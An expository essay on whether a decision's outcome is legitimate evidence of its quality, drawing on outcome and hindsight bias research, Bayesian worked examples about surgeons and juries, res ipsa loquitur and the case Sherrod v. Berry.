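# Whether outcomes are legitimate evidence about the quality of a decision

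## What does it mean to judge a decision by its outcome?

A decision made under uncertainty can turn out well or badly for reasons that have little to do with how well it was made. Managers, jurors and voters still tend to judge decisions after they know the results. Many decision analysts and psychologists hold that the result should not affect the judgment at all, and they call the error of letting it do so outcome bias. The opposing argument, which comes from probability, is that a result carries information about a decision whenever the person judging it cannot see everything that went into it.

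Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition whose chest pain had forced him to give up work he enjoyed and made travel difficult. A type of bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The operation failed and the man died. In a second version, identical except for the ending, the operation succeeded. Baron and Hershey settled on 8% after pilot work because they wanted the choice to look difficult.

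Whether the physician who lost the patient decided badly depends on what a decision is. *Introduction to Decision Analysis* (Parnell and Bresnick, 2013) uses a definition from Ronald Howard of Stanford University, in which a decision is an irrevocable allocation of resources. A company decides to buy something when it signs the contract, not when it starts thinking about the purchase. Likewise, the physician's decision is the commitment to operate, and the outcome is the patient's subsequent death or recovery. The evaluator is whoever judges the decision later, perhaps a hospital board, a jury, or the same physician a year on. The evaluator is trying to assess decision quality, which is how well the physician chose given what he or she knew or should have known at the time.

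### The stakes and the odds

Decision analysts, who use probability to help organisations with hard choices, judge a choice *ex ante*, meaning as things stood before anyone knew the result. Parnell and Bresnick call a decision good when it is logically consistent with the decision maker's preferences, alternatives and assessment of the uncertainties, all of which, in the case of surgery, are in place before the operation begins.

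A rough calculation favors the bypass. Without the operation, the man could expect about ten more years, in pain and out of work. With it, he had a 92% chance of survival and, if the life expectancy of 70 describes patients who survive, about fifteen years after that. That averages 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years, compared with 10 without the operation. The operation gives the higher average until the risk of dying from it reaches one in three, where (1 − 1/3) × 15 = 10. A cautious patient may care more about the next few years than about distant ones, which is one reason an 8% risk can still make the decision seem hard. But the physician and patient have to decide how much weight to give those years before the operation, and the man's death doesn't change any of the figures.

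In 1984 the decision theorist Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, called a decision "a bet". Judging a bet means looking at the stakes and the odds, and a bet at good odds is still a good one when it loses. Edwards thought this elementary. Baron and Hershey add the practical point that information that arrives only after a choice can play no direct part in advice to the person choosing.

People objected to judging decisions by their results long before decision analysis existed. In *Logic or the Art of Thinking*, a French textbook of 1662, Arnauld and Nicole listed the habit among the fallacies of everyday life and called it a weakness and an injustice. They summarized the reasoning as "Some people were not successful; therefore they were wrong." In their account, people hold someone who decided prudently responsible for consequences caused by chance, the malice of opponents, or events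 nobody could have foreseen. They then look for a fault that explains the failure and always find one, just as astrologers who already know what happened always find the stars that produced it.

The law of many countries supports their view. Roese and Vohs (2012) explain in *Hindsight Bias* that a court may judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted, which rules out the forensic test that came later. In one of their examples, a patient sues a physician for missing a tumour on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. A second physician, who has a more recent X-ray showing an unmistakable growth, testifies that the first should have seen it.

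The words "could reasonably have known" make the legal standard stricter than Parnell and Bresnick's. Suppose the bypass physician had never looked up the death rate and assumed it was 1%. Operating would then be consistent with the physician's own assessment of the risk, but a court could still object that a competent physician would have looked up the rate.

Leaders still learn the *ex ante* view. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) classifies judging decisions by their results as a cognitive bias and cites business experts who consider outcomes "irrelevant as a measure of decision quality". It offers successful poker players as a model, because they choose the play most likely to win even if the chance is only 51%. They use "resulting" as a disparaging word for calling a play bad because it lost. Yet the same guide lists factual competence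 among the marks of a good decision, meaning that the decision maker's picture of the situation matches how the world works, and a result may well be evidence of whether it does.

### Who knew what

The evaluator in the bypass case knows everything the physician knew. Real evaluators seldom do, so Baron and Hershey sort information about possible outcomes and their probabilities by who has it. The decision maker and the evaluator share the *joint information*, which here is the man's age, his pain and the operation's 8% death rate. Only the evaluator has the *judge information*, which includes the death, because nobody could have known of it when the physician chose. Only the decision maker has the *actor information*. The bypass case contains none, but in a real hospital the physician might have seen a scan that never reached the file, or heard from a colleague that the surgical team was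 having a bad month, and a review board reading the file a year later would know about neither.

The death may change what the board believes about the actor information. If the board does not know what odds the physician faced, it may reasonably suppose that they were worse than it would have supposed had the man lived. For example, the scan may have shown a heart too weak for surgery. Baron and Hershey call this an indirect role for the outcome and consider it appropriate. The board learns nothing from the death about the joint information, which it already has, and it cannot count the death directly against the physician, who did not know the outcome when deciding.

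They make the same point about an earlier study by Mitchell and Kalb, in which nurses read about a colleague who had left a bed railing down. A reader who learns that the patient fell out of bed may infer that the patient was not alert or slept fitfully. The nurse on the ward could have noticed either, and would then have had more reason to put the railing up. So a reader who thinks worse of the nurse after the fall may have made a sensible guess about what the nurse could see.

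The dispute over outcomes depends on what the evaluator knows about the information the actor had. If the board knows that the physician knew only that 8% of patients die, it cannot infer any hidden fact from the death. People who call outcomes irrelevant usually have such a fully informed evaluator in mind, while those who defend using outcomes are thinking of a board with an incomplete file.

An evaluator may be unable to see what the decision maker thought, as well as some of the facts. The bypass physician may have weighed the 8% risk of death carefully against the extra years, or may have operated out of habit, and an evaluator can't tell which from the printed case. The patient's death doesn't help settle this, because the risk is 8% either way. A result can be evidence about the physician's reasoning only if the reasoning affects the odds, for instance by leading a careless physician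 to operate on patients whom a careful one would have sent home. Baron and Hershey note that an evaluator also can't learn from the outcome what the decision maker valued.

On their account, outcomes can also properly inform later decisions. Someone drawing cards from a deck of unknown composition learns a little about the proportion of red cards from each draw, but would learn nothing from an ordinary deck with each card replaced, because the proportion is already known. A hospital trying out a new operation is like the person drawing from the unknown deck, and each death or recovery should change its estimate of the risk for the next patient. That change does not imply that the hospital chose badly for the first patient.

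### Two routes from the death to the verdict

An evaluator can also let the death count for more than it should, which is outcome bias. The evaluator accepts that the risk was 8% and that the physician knew nothing further, but still thinks less of the decision than if the man had recovered. Baron and Hershey designed their cases to isolate this effect. They state the odds in the text, so the reader doesn't have to infer them, and then compare verdicts on the two versions. Outside such a design, outcome bias has to be defined more narrowly, as letting an outcome change the judgment of a decision beyond what the outcome reveals about it. Baron and Hershey say explicitly that taking outcomes into account does not by itself establish a bias.

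Hindsight bias changes the evaluator's estimate of the odds. If the evaluator isn't told that the risk was 8% and has to estimate it from the man's age and condition, they might say 10% before hearing the result. After hearing that the man died, the same evaluator may feel that the risk had plainly been closer to 40%. That is above the one-in-three mark in the rough count above, so the operation now looks like a mistake. The evaluator may sincerely condemn it as a bad bet, believing that the verdict rests on the odds alone. Because the two biases affect the judgment in different ways, they can also operate together, first inflating the estimated risk and then lowering the physician's rating further because of the death itself.

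Roese and Vohs define hindsight bias as rating an event as more predictable after learning that it happened than one would have beforehand. They count more than 800 scholarly papers on the subject and divide the bias into three levels: misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"), seeing the event as inevitable ("It had to happen"), and crediting oneself with foresight ("I knew it would happen"). Someone judging another person's decision, with no forecast of their own to misremember, is most prone to seeing the outcome as inevitable.

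Whether this is always a mistake is in dispute. The philosopher Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, complains that many definitions of the phenomenon are vague, and offers more exact ones. Let H be the claim that turned out true, here that the man would die from the operation. Let ES(H) be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the physician's evidence supported H at the time. The evaluator cannot be sure of this number and has only an expectation of it. On one of Hedden's definitions, the evaluator shows hindsight bias when

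E[ES(H) | H] > E[ES(H)],

that is, when the evaluator expects the physician's evidence to have pointed more strongly towards death once the death is known. Nothing in the inequality implies an error. Hedden argues that the shift is often rational, because the truth of H is some evidence about what the physician's evidence was and about what it supported. For the board that never saw the scan, this is much the same inference that Baron and Hershey allow. An evaluator can still overdo it, as Hedden grants, by shifting further than the evidence warrants or by shifting for comfort.

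### The exception that Baron and Hershey made

Baron and Hershey, who named outcome bias, also defended judging by outcomes in the same paper. If an evaluator knows only the result, they wrote, it is "a reasonable prima facie hypothesis" that a bad result, such as a space-shuttle accident, came from a badly made decision. Governments, for instance, do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Results are most useful when the decision maker knows much that the evaluator does not, especially if the decision maker has a motive to deceive the evaluator about it, as a physician facing a lawsuit might. Baron and Hershey regard judging by results as a generally useful rule of thumb, and think the bias comes mainly from applying it where it does not fit.

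Arnauld and Nicole also noticed the evaluator's ignorance but drew the opposite conclusion. They saw it as the source of the injustice, because people who do not know the true causes of things substitute others according to events, praising those who succeed and blaming those who do not. But earlier in the same chapter they discuss "equivocal signs", which can mean several things, as silence can be a mark of modesty or of stupidity. There they object only to settling on one reading without a specific reason. A death on the operating table is equivocal in the same way, since it may follow a bad decision or a good one that carried an 8% risk of death. An equivocal sign can still favour one reading over the other, however.

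The decision analysts Parnell and Bresnick believe that people who consistently make good decisions will get more good outcomes than they otherwise would. If they are right, bad outcomes must be more common after bad decisions than after good ones, so an evaluator who sees only a bad outcome has some reason to suspect a bad decision.

Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when judging by outcomes is justified, and criticised other researchers for failing to establish that it was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on "a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent", and that one can study how people judge by outcomes without first deciding whether they are wrong to. Affirming the consequent is the logical fallacy of reasoning that because bad decisions end badly and this one ended badly, it was a bad decision. Arnauld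 and Nicole complained of reasoning with this form. In the probabilistic version, a bad ending only raises the chance that the decision was bad. How far the man's death raises it depends on how much more often patients die after bad decisions to operate than after good ones.

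## How much does one outcome tell an evaluator who cannot see the reasoning?

In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin (2016) imagines 200 decisions, half of them good and half bad. Of the 100 good decisions, 75 turn out well and 25 badly. Of the 100 bad ones, 25 turn out well and 75 badly. An evaluator who picks one of the 200 at random, and knows nothing else about it, should give it a 50% chance of being bad. If the evaluator then learns that it turned out badly, the chance rises to 75%, because 75 of the 100 decisions that turned out badly were bad. If the evaluator instead learns that it turned out well, the chance falls to 25%.

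Wittlin writes about American courts, where judges often treat an outcome as irrelevant to whether someone acted reasonably. Pelled (2023), in *The skewing effect of outcome evidence*, describes a debate over whether jurors who raise their estimate of fault after a bad outcome are updating properly or showing hindsight bias. Wittlin defends the updating, though she regards hindsight bias as real and troubling.

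### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives Wittlin's answer without the counting. It is simplest in odds. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The prior odds are the evaluator's odds, before learning the outcome, that the decision was bad, and the posterior odds are the odds after learning it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the outcome after a bad decision divided by its probability after a good one. Among Wittlin's 200 decisions, the ratio for a bad result is 75% divided by 25%, or 3, so prior odds of 1 to 1 become posterior odds of 3 to 1.

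In *Modeling Relevance*, Lempert (1977) presented this form of the rule to lawyers as a model of how a completely rational juror would treat any new evidence. In one of Wittlin's examples, a juror who gives a murder defendant a 25% chance of being guilty hears an eyewitness. If the juror thinks the testimony is six times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent, the odds of guilt rise from 1:3 to 6:3, or a two-thirds chance. An outcome enters the formula in the same way, and it changes nothing when its likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

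The ratio was 1 in Baron and Hershey's bypass case because the patient had an 8% risk of dying however the physician had reached the decision. Suppose a hospital board cannot see how its surgeons chose their patients, and 10% of decisions to operate are bad because the surgeon accepted a patient whom a careful colleague would have sent home. Suppose also that 8% of patients die after good decisions and 24% after bad ones. Out of 1,000 operations, the board should expect the following.

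| | Patient dies | Patient survives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good decision | 72 | 828 | 900 |
| Bad decision | 24 | 76 | 100 |
| All decisions | 96 | 904 | 1,000 |

Of the 96 deaths, 24 follow bad decisions, so a death raises the probability of a bad decision from 10% to 25%. The likelihood ratio is 3, the same as in Wittlin's world, where a bad result raised the probability to 75%. The difference comes entirely from the prior, since bad decisions are uncommon at this hospital. A death would make a bad decision more likely than not only if the likelihood ratio were above 9, which would require more than 72% of bad decisions to be followed by death.

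Survival lowers the probability that the decision was bad only from 10% to about 8% (76 out of 904). Most patients survive after either kind of decision, so survival is weak evidence of which kind it was. A death is stronger evidence because Bayes' rule uses the ratio of the two rates, not the difference, which is 16 percentage points for both outcomes. The death rate after bad decisions (24%) is three times the rate after good ones (8%), while the survival rate after bad decisions (76%) is more than four-fifths of the rate after good ones (92%).

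The board could also have predicted this lopsidedness before anyone operated. Its estimates after the two possible results, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to its starting estimate. Here, 0.096 × 25% + 0.904 × 8.4% is about 10%. If the average were anything else, the board would have had reason to change its estimate without waiting for the result. The estimate can therefore move a long way after a rare outcome, but only slightly in the opposite direction after the common one.

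Since the prior matters so much, lawyers have argued about where a court should get it. Judge Richard Posner and the law professor Edward Cheng, both cited by Wittlin, hold that an unbiased civil court should start from even odds. In the surgeon's case this would raise the 25% to 75%, and the death alone could decide a lawsuit. Wittlin prefers to start from how common bad conduct is. She might say that few of the drivers who change lanes on a given day do so negligently, but that the proportion is much larger among those who hit another car while doing it. On this view, a juror should start with the first proportion and raise it to account for the collision. That seems right if the aim is an accurate verdict, though the starting figure must cover all drivers, including those who never end up in court.

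### Size and type of harm

So far the board has recorded only whether the patient lived, but a fuller description of the result can change the ratio a great deal. Wittlin compares three advisers whose clients all asked for a safe investment. The investments lose 2%, 40% and 99% of their value. Competent advisers often make small losses, and negligent ones make them only slightly more often, so the 2% loss is weak evidence of negligence. Large losses are less likely under competent management. A 99% loss may be so unlikely even under a negligent adviser that it points to fraud, which an evaluator who compared only competent and negligent advisers would miss.

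However, a less severe harm can be stronger evidence of carelessness than a worse one. Wittlin contrasts a sponge left in a patient's abdomen with a fatal heart attack after surgery. Careful surgical teams almost never leave a sponge behind, whereas heart attacks follow careful and careless treatment at more similar rates. In an invented example, careful teams leave a sponge in one patient in 100,000 and careless teams in one in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is then 100, and a 10% prior probability of carelessness rises to 92%. If fatal heart attacks follow 2% of careful operations and 3% of careless ones, the ratio is 1.5, and the same prior rises only to 14%.

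The law has long had a doctrine for accidents like the sponge. In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window and injured a pedestrian. Chief Baron Pollock said that in some cases *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", and the mere fact of the accident is evidence of negligence. Courts have since applied the doctrine to sponges, cars that run off empty roads and livestock loose on a public street. A jury may find the surgeon, driver or farmer liable without knowing exactly what he or she did wrong.

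In Bayesian terms, these accidents have a very high likelihood ratio. Wittlin thinks courts would need a separate doctrine much less if they weighed every outcome by its ratio.

Some courts have considered only one of the two probabilities in the ratio, as Kaye (1979) showed in *Probability Theory Meets Res Ipsa Loquitur*. The standard wording of the time let a jury infer negligence from an event that "ordinarily does not occur in the absence of negligence". In one Oregon case, a patient's face was partly paralysed after ear surgery. An expert testified that paralysis would not ordinarily occur if the surgeon took due care, and the state's Supreme Court considered this an adequate basis for the inference. But an injury that is rare after careful surgery can be nearly as rare after careless surgery.

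The same court had reasoned better in an earlier case, about a man who went into hospital to have a tumour removed from the back of his chest and came out paralysed from the waist down. The court asked whether such an injury, when it occurs, is ordinarily the result of negligence, and found no evidence that it was.

Kaye's figures show how hard it is to infer negligence from an injury alone. Suppose that one surgeon in ten is negligent in a certain operation. If negligent surgeons injure 90% of their patients and careful ones injure 80%, an injury raises the probability of negligence from 10% to 11%. If the rates are 90% and 10%, an injury is nine times as likely with a negligent surgeon, and the probability rises to exactly 50%. Even then the patient should lose, because a civil plaintiff has to show that negligence is more likely than not.

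Kaye also treats the absence of direct evidence as relevant. If a plaintiff could have called a witness to the alleged carelessness but relies on the accident alone, the jury has some reason to think the witness would not have helped. Suppose the prior probability of negligence is 50%, and plaintiffs are three times as likely to offer no direct evidence when the defendant was careful as when the defendant was negligent. The accident must then be more than three times as likely under negligence as under care to bring the probability of negligence above 50%.

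Not everyone accepts a very high ratio as enough. Twerski (2009), in *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, points out that a generalization about a type of accident cannot establish what a particular defendant did on a particular day. In his example, a plane crashes during a large storm. Negligence may explain most crashes, but a sudden shift in the wind can bring down a well-flown plane. Twerski writes that "the generalization should lose" when it conflicts with hard evidence of a storm, and he thinks a judge should hesitate before asking a jury to choose between them.

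Bayes' rule can account for the storm, which makes a careful pilot more likely to crash and so lowers the likelihood ratio towards 1. Kaye considers a similar crash in a snow squall. He would let a jury find against the pilot if negligence still made the crash more likely, since nobody could have produced direct evidence of the last few minutes. Twerski and Kaye could agree on the formula and still disagree about the verdict, because neither has figures for how often careful pilots crash in storms.

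### When a death favours the surgeon

All of this assumes that bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good decisions do, which is not always true. Wittlin imagines a treatment that costs $1,000,000 and has a 25% chance of saving a patient's life, and another that costs $50,000 and has a 15% chance. Whichever treatment a hospital chooses, the patient's death or survival cannot show whether the hospital weighed cost against benefit correctly. If the cheaper treatment is the better use of the money, patients will die more often after the better decision.

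When the best people get the hardest work, a bad outcome can make it more likely that one of them was responsible. Suppose a hospital's best surgeons take the hardest cases and lose 20% of their patients, while its weaker surgeons lose 10%. Each group does half the operations. The board learns that a patient has died but not who operated. The likelihood ratio for a weaker surgeon is 10% divided by 20%, or one half, so the death lowers the probability that a weaker surgeon operated from 50% to 33%.

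The best surgeons may still be better with every kind of patient. Say they lose 24% of high-risk patients and 4% of low-risk ones, while the weaker surgeons lose 30% and 5%. If 80% of the best surgeons' patients are high-risk, but only 20% of the weaker surgeons' patients are, the best surgeons lose 20% of their patients overall and the weaker surgeons lose 10%. A board that already knew the patient was high-risk would compare 30% with 24%, a ratio of 1.25, so the death would count slightly against the surgeon after all.

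*Consultants or Trainees* compares consultants (senior surgeons) with trainees across 6,689 heart bypass operations. In the raw figures, the consultants' patients died at a 26% higher rate over the following five years. But the consultants had taken more of the urgent cases and more patients whose hearts were failing to pump enough blood. After adjustment for the patients' other illnesses, the difference fell to 2%, well within the range of chance. Someone who saw only the raw figures would have been right to treat a death as faint evidence that a consultant had operated, but not as evidence of poor surgery. *Safety of Training* (Sinha, Dimagli and colleagues, 2023), which covers 216,994 heart operations in the UK, also found that consultants operated on higher-risk patients. Their patients scored 1.74 on a standard measure of surgical risk, against 1.26 for trainees' patients.

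Risk adjustment can correct only for the risks that are recorded. *Learning by Doing and Endogenous Patient-Physician Matching*, which models 121,801 bypass cases in New York State, implies that hospitals give junior surgeons patients who are easier in ways the data do not capture. Surgeons may also differ in how they label risk. When researchers found that New York's better heart surgeons treated higher-risk patients, the blog Healthcare Economist (2007) cautioned that those surgeons might simply be labelling more of their patients as high-risk.

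Across whole hospitals, adjusted death rates have a mixed record as evidence of poor care. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, a systematic review, found up to 26 studies in which better care went with lower adjusted mortality, though in three of them the correlation depended on a single unusual hospital. Sixteen studies found no correlation, and nine found better care at hospitals with higher adjusted mortality. An evaluator who assumes that the likelihood ratio is above 1, even after adjustment, is relying on a relationship that many of these studies did not find.

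Surgeons may also change which cases they take once they know their patients' deaths are being counted. In a survey described in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to perform a high-risk bypass than an equally risky aortic repair. The state published results for bypasses but not for aortic repairs. A surgeon who turns high-risk bypass patients away will have fewer deaths without operating any better.

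### How slowly results add up

If one result is weak evidence, an evaluator can wait for more. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a decision maker succeeds 60% of the time or only 50%, and starts out thinking the two equally likely. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Each failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the true rate is 60%, a typical run of ten results contains six successes and four failures, which multiply the odds by 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.22. After ten results the evaluator has learned almost nothing. To reach odds of 20 to 1 takes, on average, about

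ln 20 / (0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8) ≈ 149

results. An investor who makes one large decision a month would need more than twelve years, and the sum assumes that the results are independent and that the investor's skill stays the same throughout.

Bigger differences take fewer cases to detect. If one surgeon always chose patients badly and lost 24% of them, and another always chose well and lost 8%, an evaluator starting again from even odds would need about 25 operations on average to identify the bad one at 20 to 1. About six survivals would cancel the effect of one death.

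Real surgeons lose far fewer patients than that. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) calculated how well surgeons with high death rates can be identified from the figures that the National Health Service in England has published for individual surgeons since 2013. A typical colon cancer surgeon performed 55 operations in three years, and 3% of patients nationally died within 90 days. If a surgeon's true death rate were three times as high, there would be only about a 20% chance that 55 operations would put the surgeon above a limit that an average surgeon has a 2.5% chance of crossing by luck. Raising the chance of detection to 90% would take more than 200 operations. In thyroid surgery, where 0.08% of patients die, a surgeon with five times the normal death rate could probably work an entire career without standing out.

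All but one of the surgeons in the published figures had acceptable results. Harrison and colleagues conclude that a normal death rate is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance. This fits the earlier calculation, in which survival changed the board's estimate very little. They recommend measuring more common outcomes, such as complications or how well patients function afterwards. Each operation would then give an evaluator more evidence, provided that these outcomes still depend on the surgeon.

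American data raise doubts on that last point. According to *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance*, Quinn and colleagues examined seven outcome measures for 2,724 physicians at 51 Illinois hospitals over 30 months. The median reliability was 0.1, on a scale where 1 would mean that the differences in results entirely reflected real differences between physicians rather than chance.

### The missing numbers

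A board rarely knows what share of its surgeons' decisions are bad, or how often patients die after good and bad ones. It could try to estimate both from similar cases, but every case is similar to others in many ways. Evidence scholars call this the reference class problem. In Wittlin's illustration, jurors want to know how likely a broker was to give fraudulent advice. They could look at all brokers, American brokers, or brokers in New York City. They could also divide brokers by sex or age, or count only those whose clients found them through subway advertisements. Each class may give a different figure, and the only class that fits the case perfectly contains only that case.

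Wittlin grants that nobody can get data on a class of one, but replies that jurors usually have no figures for the broader classes either, so a perfectly chosen class would not help them much. They will judge roughly, from their experience of life rather than from numbers, and may still reasonably think a defendant somewhat more likely to have been negligent after learning of the harm. Her argument also doesn't depend on Bayes' rule. On a rival account of legal proof, jurors choose whichever story best explains the evidence. A story in which a doctor ignored literature warning against a treatment explains a patient's death better than one in which the doctor did everything right.

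This is a good defence of taking outcomes into account, but it leaves very uncertain how much an outcome should change the evaluator's judgment. Suppose the hospital board can estimate only that between 5% and 20% of decisions to operate are bad, and that death is between two and five times as likely after a bad one. After a death, the probability that the decision was bad could be anywhere from about 10%, which would hardly justify a conversation with the surgeon, to 56%, which would be enough to win a lawsuit.

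Case mix makes the problem worse, because the choice of comparison group can determine whether an outcome counts for or against the surgeon. When the best surgeons took the hardest cases, a death counted in the surgeon's favour if the board compared all patients, but against the surgeon if it compared only high-risk ones. Jurors can't work out which comparison to make from their experience of life, because they need to know how the hospital assigns its patients.

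## Can an outcome reveal what the decision maker knew?

A microwave oven explodes in a customer's flat, and the customer sues the manufacturer. The jurors must decide whether the company knew the oven was dangerous when it began selling it. They never saw the company's tests, and its engineers may be reluctant to describe them. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, argues that the explosion should make the jurors more confident that ovens had also exploded in the company's laboratory.

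Sanchirico, a professor of law and business, was replying to legal scholars who treated this kind of reasoning as hindsight bias. He distinguishes two habits that go by that name. In the first, people who know the outcome overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Sanchirico agrees that this is a mistake, because the question asks them to set the outcome aside. In the second, they overestimate how well someone else could have predicted it. He thinks it is rational to adjust this estimate somewhat in light of the outcome, because they don't know what the other person knew and the outcome may be a clue to it.

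### From the explosion to the laboratory

He argues that the explosion should raise the jurors' estimate of the chance that the company knew the oven was dangerous. The explosion raises their estimate of how dangerous the oven was all along, and the more dangerous it was, the more likely it is that the people who designed and tested it noticed. If the company could foresee everything, the explosion would prove that it had known.

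The argument works only if the decision maker was in a position to know about the risk and is now unable or unwilling to tell the evaluator everything. Sanchirico thinks both conditions often hold in court, where defendants usually know their products better than jurors do and have reason to withhold some of that knowledge.

He sketched an experiment to make the argument exact. The experimenter fills one urn with 75 red balls and 25 black ones, and another with 25 red and 75 black, then tosses a coin to choose between them. Nobody else can see inside the chosen urn. While group 2 waits outside, the experimenter draws a ball, shows it to group 1 and puts it back. Group 2 returns and learns that group 1 has seen a ball, but is not told its colour. The experimenter then draws a second ball in front of everyone. Group 1 represents the manufacturer and group 2 represents the jury. The private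 ball represents the laboratory tests, the public ball represents the customer's oven, and red means an explosion.

By Bayes' rule, group 1 should give the mostly red urn a 75% chance if its private ball was red, and 25% if it was black. Before the public draw, group 2 has no reason to think either colour of ball more likely, so its expectation of group 1's belief is 50%, midway between 75% and 25%.

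If the experimenter ran the whole procedure 160 times, the two draws should come out on average as follows.

| | Public ball red | Public ball black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 saw red | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Group 1 saw black | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| All runs | 80 | 80 | 160 |

Suppose the public ball is red. Of the 80 runs in which that happens, 60 use the mostly red urn and 20 the mostly black one. Group 1 will have seen a red ball in three quarters of the 60, which is 45, and in a quarter of the 20, which is 5. That makes 50 out of 80, so the probability that group 1 saw red rises from 50% to 62.5%. Group 2's expectation of what group 1 believed rises as well, to

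0.625 × 75% + 0.375 × 25% = 56.25%.

Group 2 concludes only that group 1 is more likely to have seen red, and the table shows how much more likely. Lipshitz's complaint about affirming the consequent would apply if group 2 concluded that group 1 must have seen red.

But the increase is small. The same public ball raises group 2's own probability for the mostly red urn from 50% to 75%, a rise of 25 percentage points, while its expectation of group 1's belief should rise by only 6.25 points. A juror who assumes that the manufacturer believed what the juror now believes will raise that estimate four times as much as they should. The explosion gives the jurors good reason to believe that the oven was dangerous but much less reason to believe that the manufacturer knew it.

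The gap narrows when group 1 is better informed. If group 1 had seen three private balls instead of one, a red public ball would raise group 2's expectation of group 1's belief to about 63%. If group 1 had looked inside the urn, it would rise to 75%. An explosion is therefore better evidence about what a company knew if the company tested thousands of ovens than if it tested two.

### Reasons to conceal

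Now suppose group 1, which has been silent so far, announces that its ball was black. If group 2 is certain the announcement is honest, the public draw is irrelevant, because group 2 already knows that group 1 gave the mostly red urn a 25% chance. If group 1 would have said "black" whatever it saw, the announcement is uninformative, and a red public ball raises the probability that group 1 saw red to 62.5%, as before. If group 1 would lie half the time after seeing red, the announcement lowers the probability that it saw red from 50% to 33%, and a red public ball then raises it to 45%.

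This is why Baron and Hershey thought outcomes especially useful for judging decision makers with a motive to deceive. In a passage of their 1992 article that Sanchirico quotes, Hershey and Baron extended the point to any decision maker who "has, or ought to have" more information than the evaluator. They called the outcome in such cases "a valid, albeit imperfect, indicator of decision quality".

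The words "ought to have" apply to a company that never tested its ovens. If group 1 could have looked at a private ball but declined, its belief was 50% regardless of the public ball's color, so that color is no evidence of what the group believed. But a red public ball still raises from 50% to 62.5% the probability that the private ball would have been red. Similarly, jurors who think the company should have run tests can use the explosion as evidence of what the tests would have found.

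### Evidence usually points towards the truth

Hedden reaches a similar conclusion without first estimating the true risk. He begins with an evaluator who knows nothing about the decision maker's evidence and then learns that some claim is true. If only truths count as evidence, the evaluator can rule out that the evidence proved the claim false, because truths cannot entail a falsehood. The evaluator can also reasonably believe that evidence supports truths more often than falsehoods. Hedden considers this a much weaker assumption than that the world is orderly or predictable, and thinks that denying it comes close to doubting everything. So learning that the claim is true should make the evaluator more confident that the decision maker's evidence supported it. Since people's confidence usually follows their evidence at least roughly, the decision maker probably found the claim more credible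 too.

Real evaluators start with more information than this. In one study that Hedden discusses, participants judged a railway company after reading expert testimony on the causes of derailments, an official declaration that a stretch of track was hazardous, and the company's appeal against that declaration. But a long-serving railway employee would have seen many things that no short set of documents can convey, and news of a derailment is some evidence about what those things were.

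Hedden makes an exception for systematically misleading evidence. If an evaluator knew that an evil demon had been planting false clues, learning that a claim was true should make the evaluator less confident that the decision maker's evidence supported it. A dishonest supplier could have the same effect by forging safety certificates for its defective parts. If a part failed, the factory would be more likely to have received a certificate saying the part was safe, so the failure would count in the factory's favour. In the urn experiment, if someone secretly swapped each private ball for one of the other colour before group 1 saw it, a red public ball would lower the probability that group 1 saw red from 50% to 37.5%.

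His argument also applies to decisions that depend on an existing fact. When a police officer decides whether to shoot, the suspect either has a gun in his coat or doesn't, whereas an oven only has some chance of exploding later.

### An unarmed driver

On 8 December 1979, Willie Berry, a police officer in Joliet, Illinois, stopped a car near a shop that had just reported a robbery. He recognised the passenger and thought he fitted the robber's description. Berry later testified that he had to tell the two men three times to raise their hands. He approached with his gun raised. He said the driver, Ronald Sherrod, then quickly reached into his coat as though for a weapon. Berry shot him dead. Sherrod was unarmed. His father sued, and the trial judge allowed the jury to hear that fact. The jury awarded about $1.6 million.

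The officer appealed, and in *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988) the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial. The majority held that the jurors should not have learned that Sherrod was unarmed. The legal test was whether Berry acted reasonably on the information he had when he fired, and he did not know that Sherrod was unarmed. The majority feared that jurors would conclude from this fact alone that the shooting was unreasonable.

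The majority was right that jurors should judge Berry on what he knew, but the jurors first had to determine what that was, and much of the evidence came from Berry himself. Judge Cummings, who dissented, pointed out that the witnesses had given conflicting descriptions of Sherrod's movement and that some had contradicted themselves. Berry's partner testified that he had no doubt Sherrod was reaching for a weapon but also, according to Cummings, that he had not felt in danger. Whether it was reasonable to shoot depended largely on how Sherrod had moved. Cummings thought the fact that Sherrod had no gun made some of the descriptions more probable than others, and made it less likely that Berry had believed himself to be in danger. Four of the eleven judges considered evidence that Sherrod was unarmed relevant, including one who voted for a new trial on other grounds.

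The case meets both of Sanchirico's conditions. Berry saw the movement at close range, and the man who could best have contradicted him was dead. As a defendant, Berry also had a strong reason to describe the movement as threatening.

The majority allowed an exception that undermines its reasoning. If Berry had testified to seeing a shiny metal object in Sherrod's hand, the jurors could have learned that there was no gun, because that fact would have borne on Berry's credibility. But Berry described only a movement, so the majority held that what was in Sherrod's coat did not contradict him. Cummings replied that evidence can make testimony less credible without flatly contradicting it. The exception also gives officers an incentive to be vague, because testimony about a gesture is harder to check than testimony about a gun.

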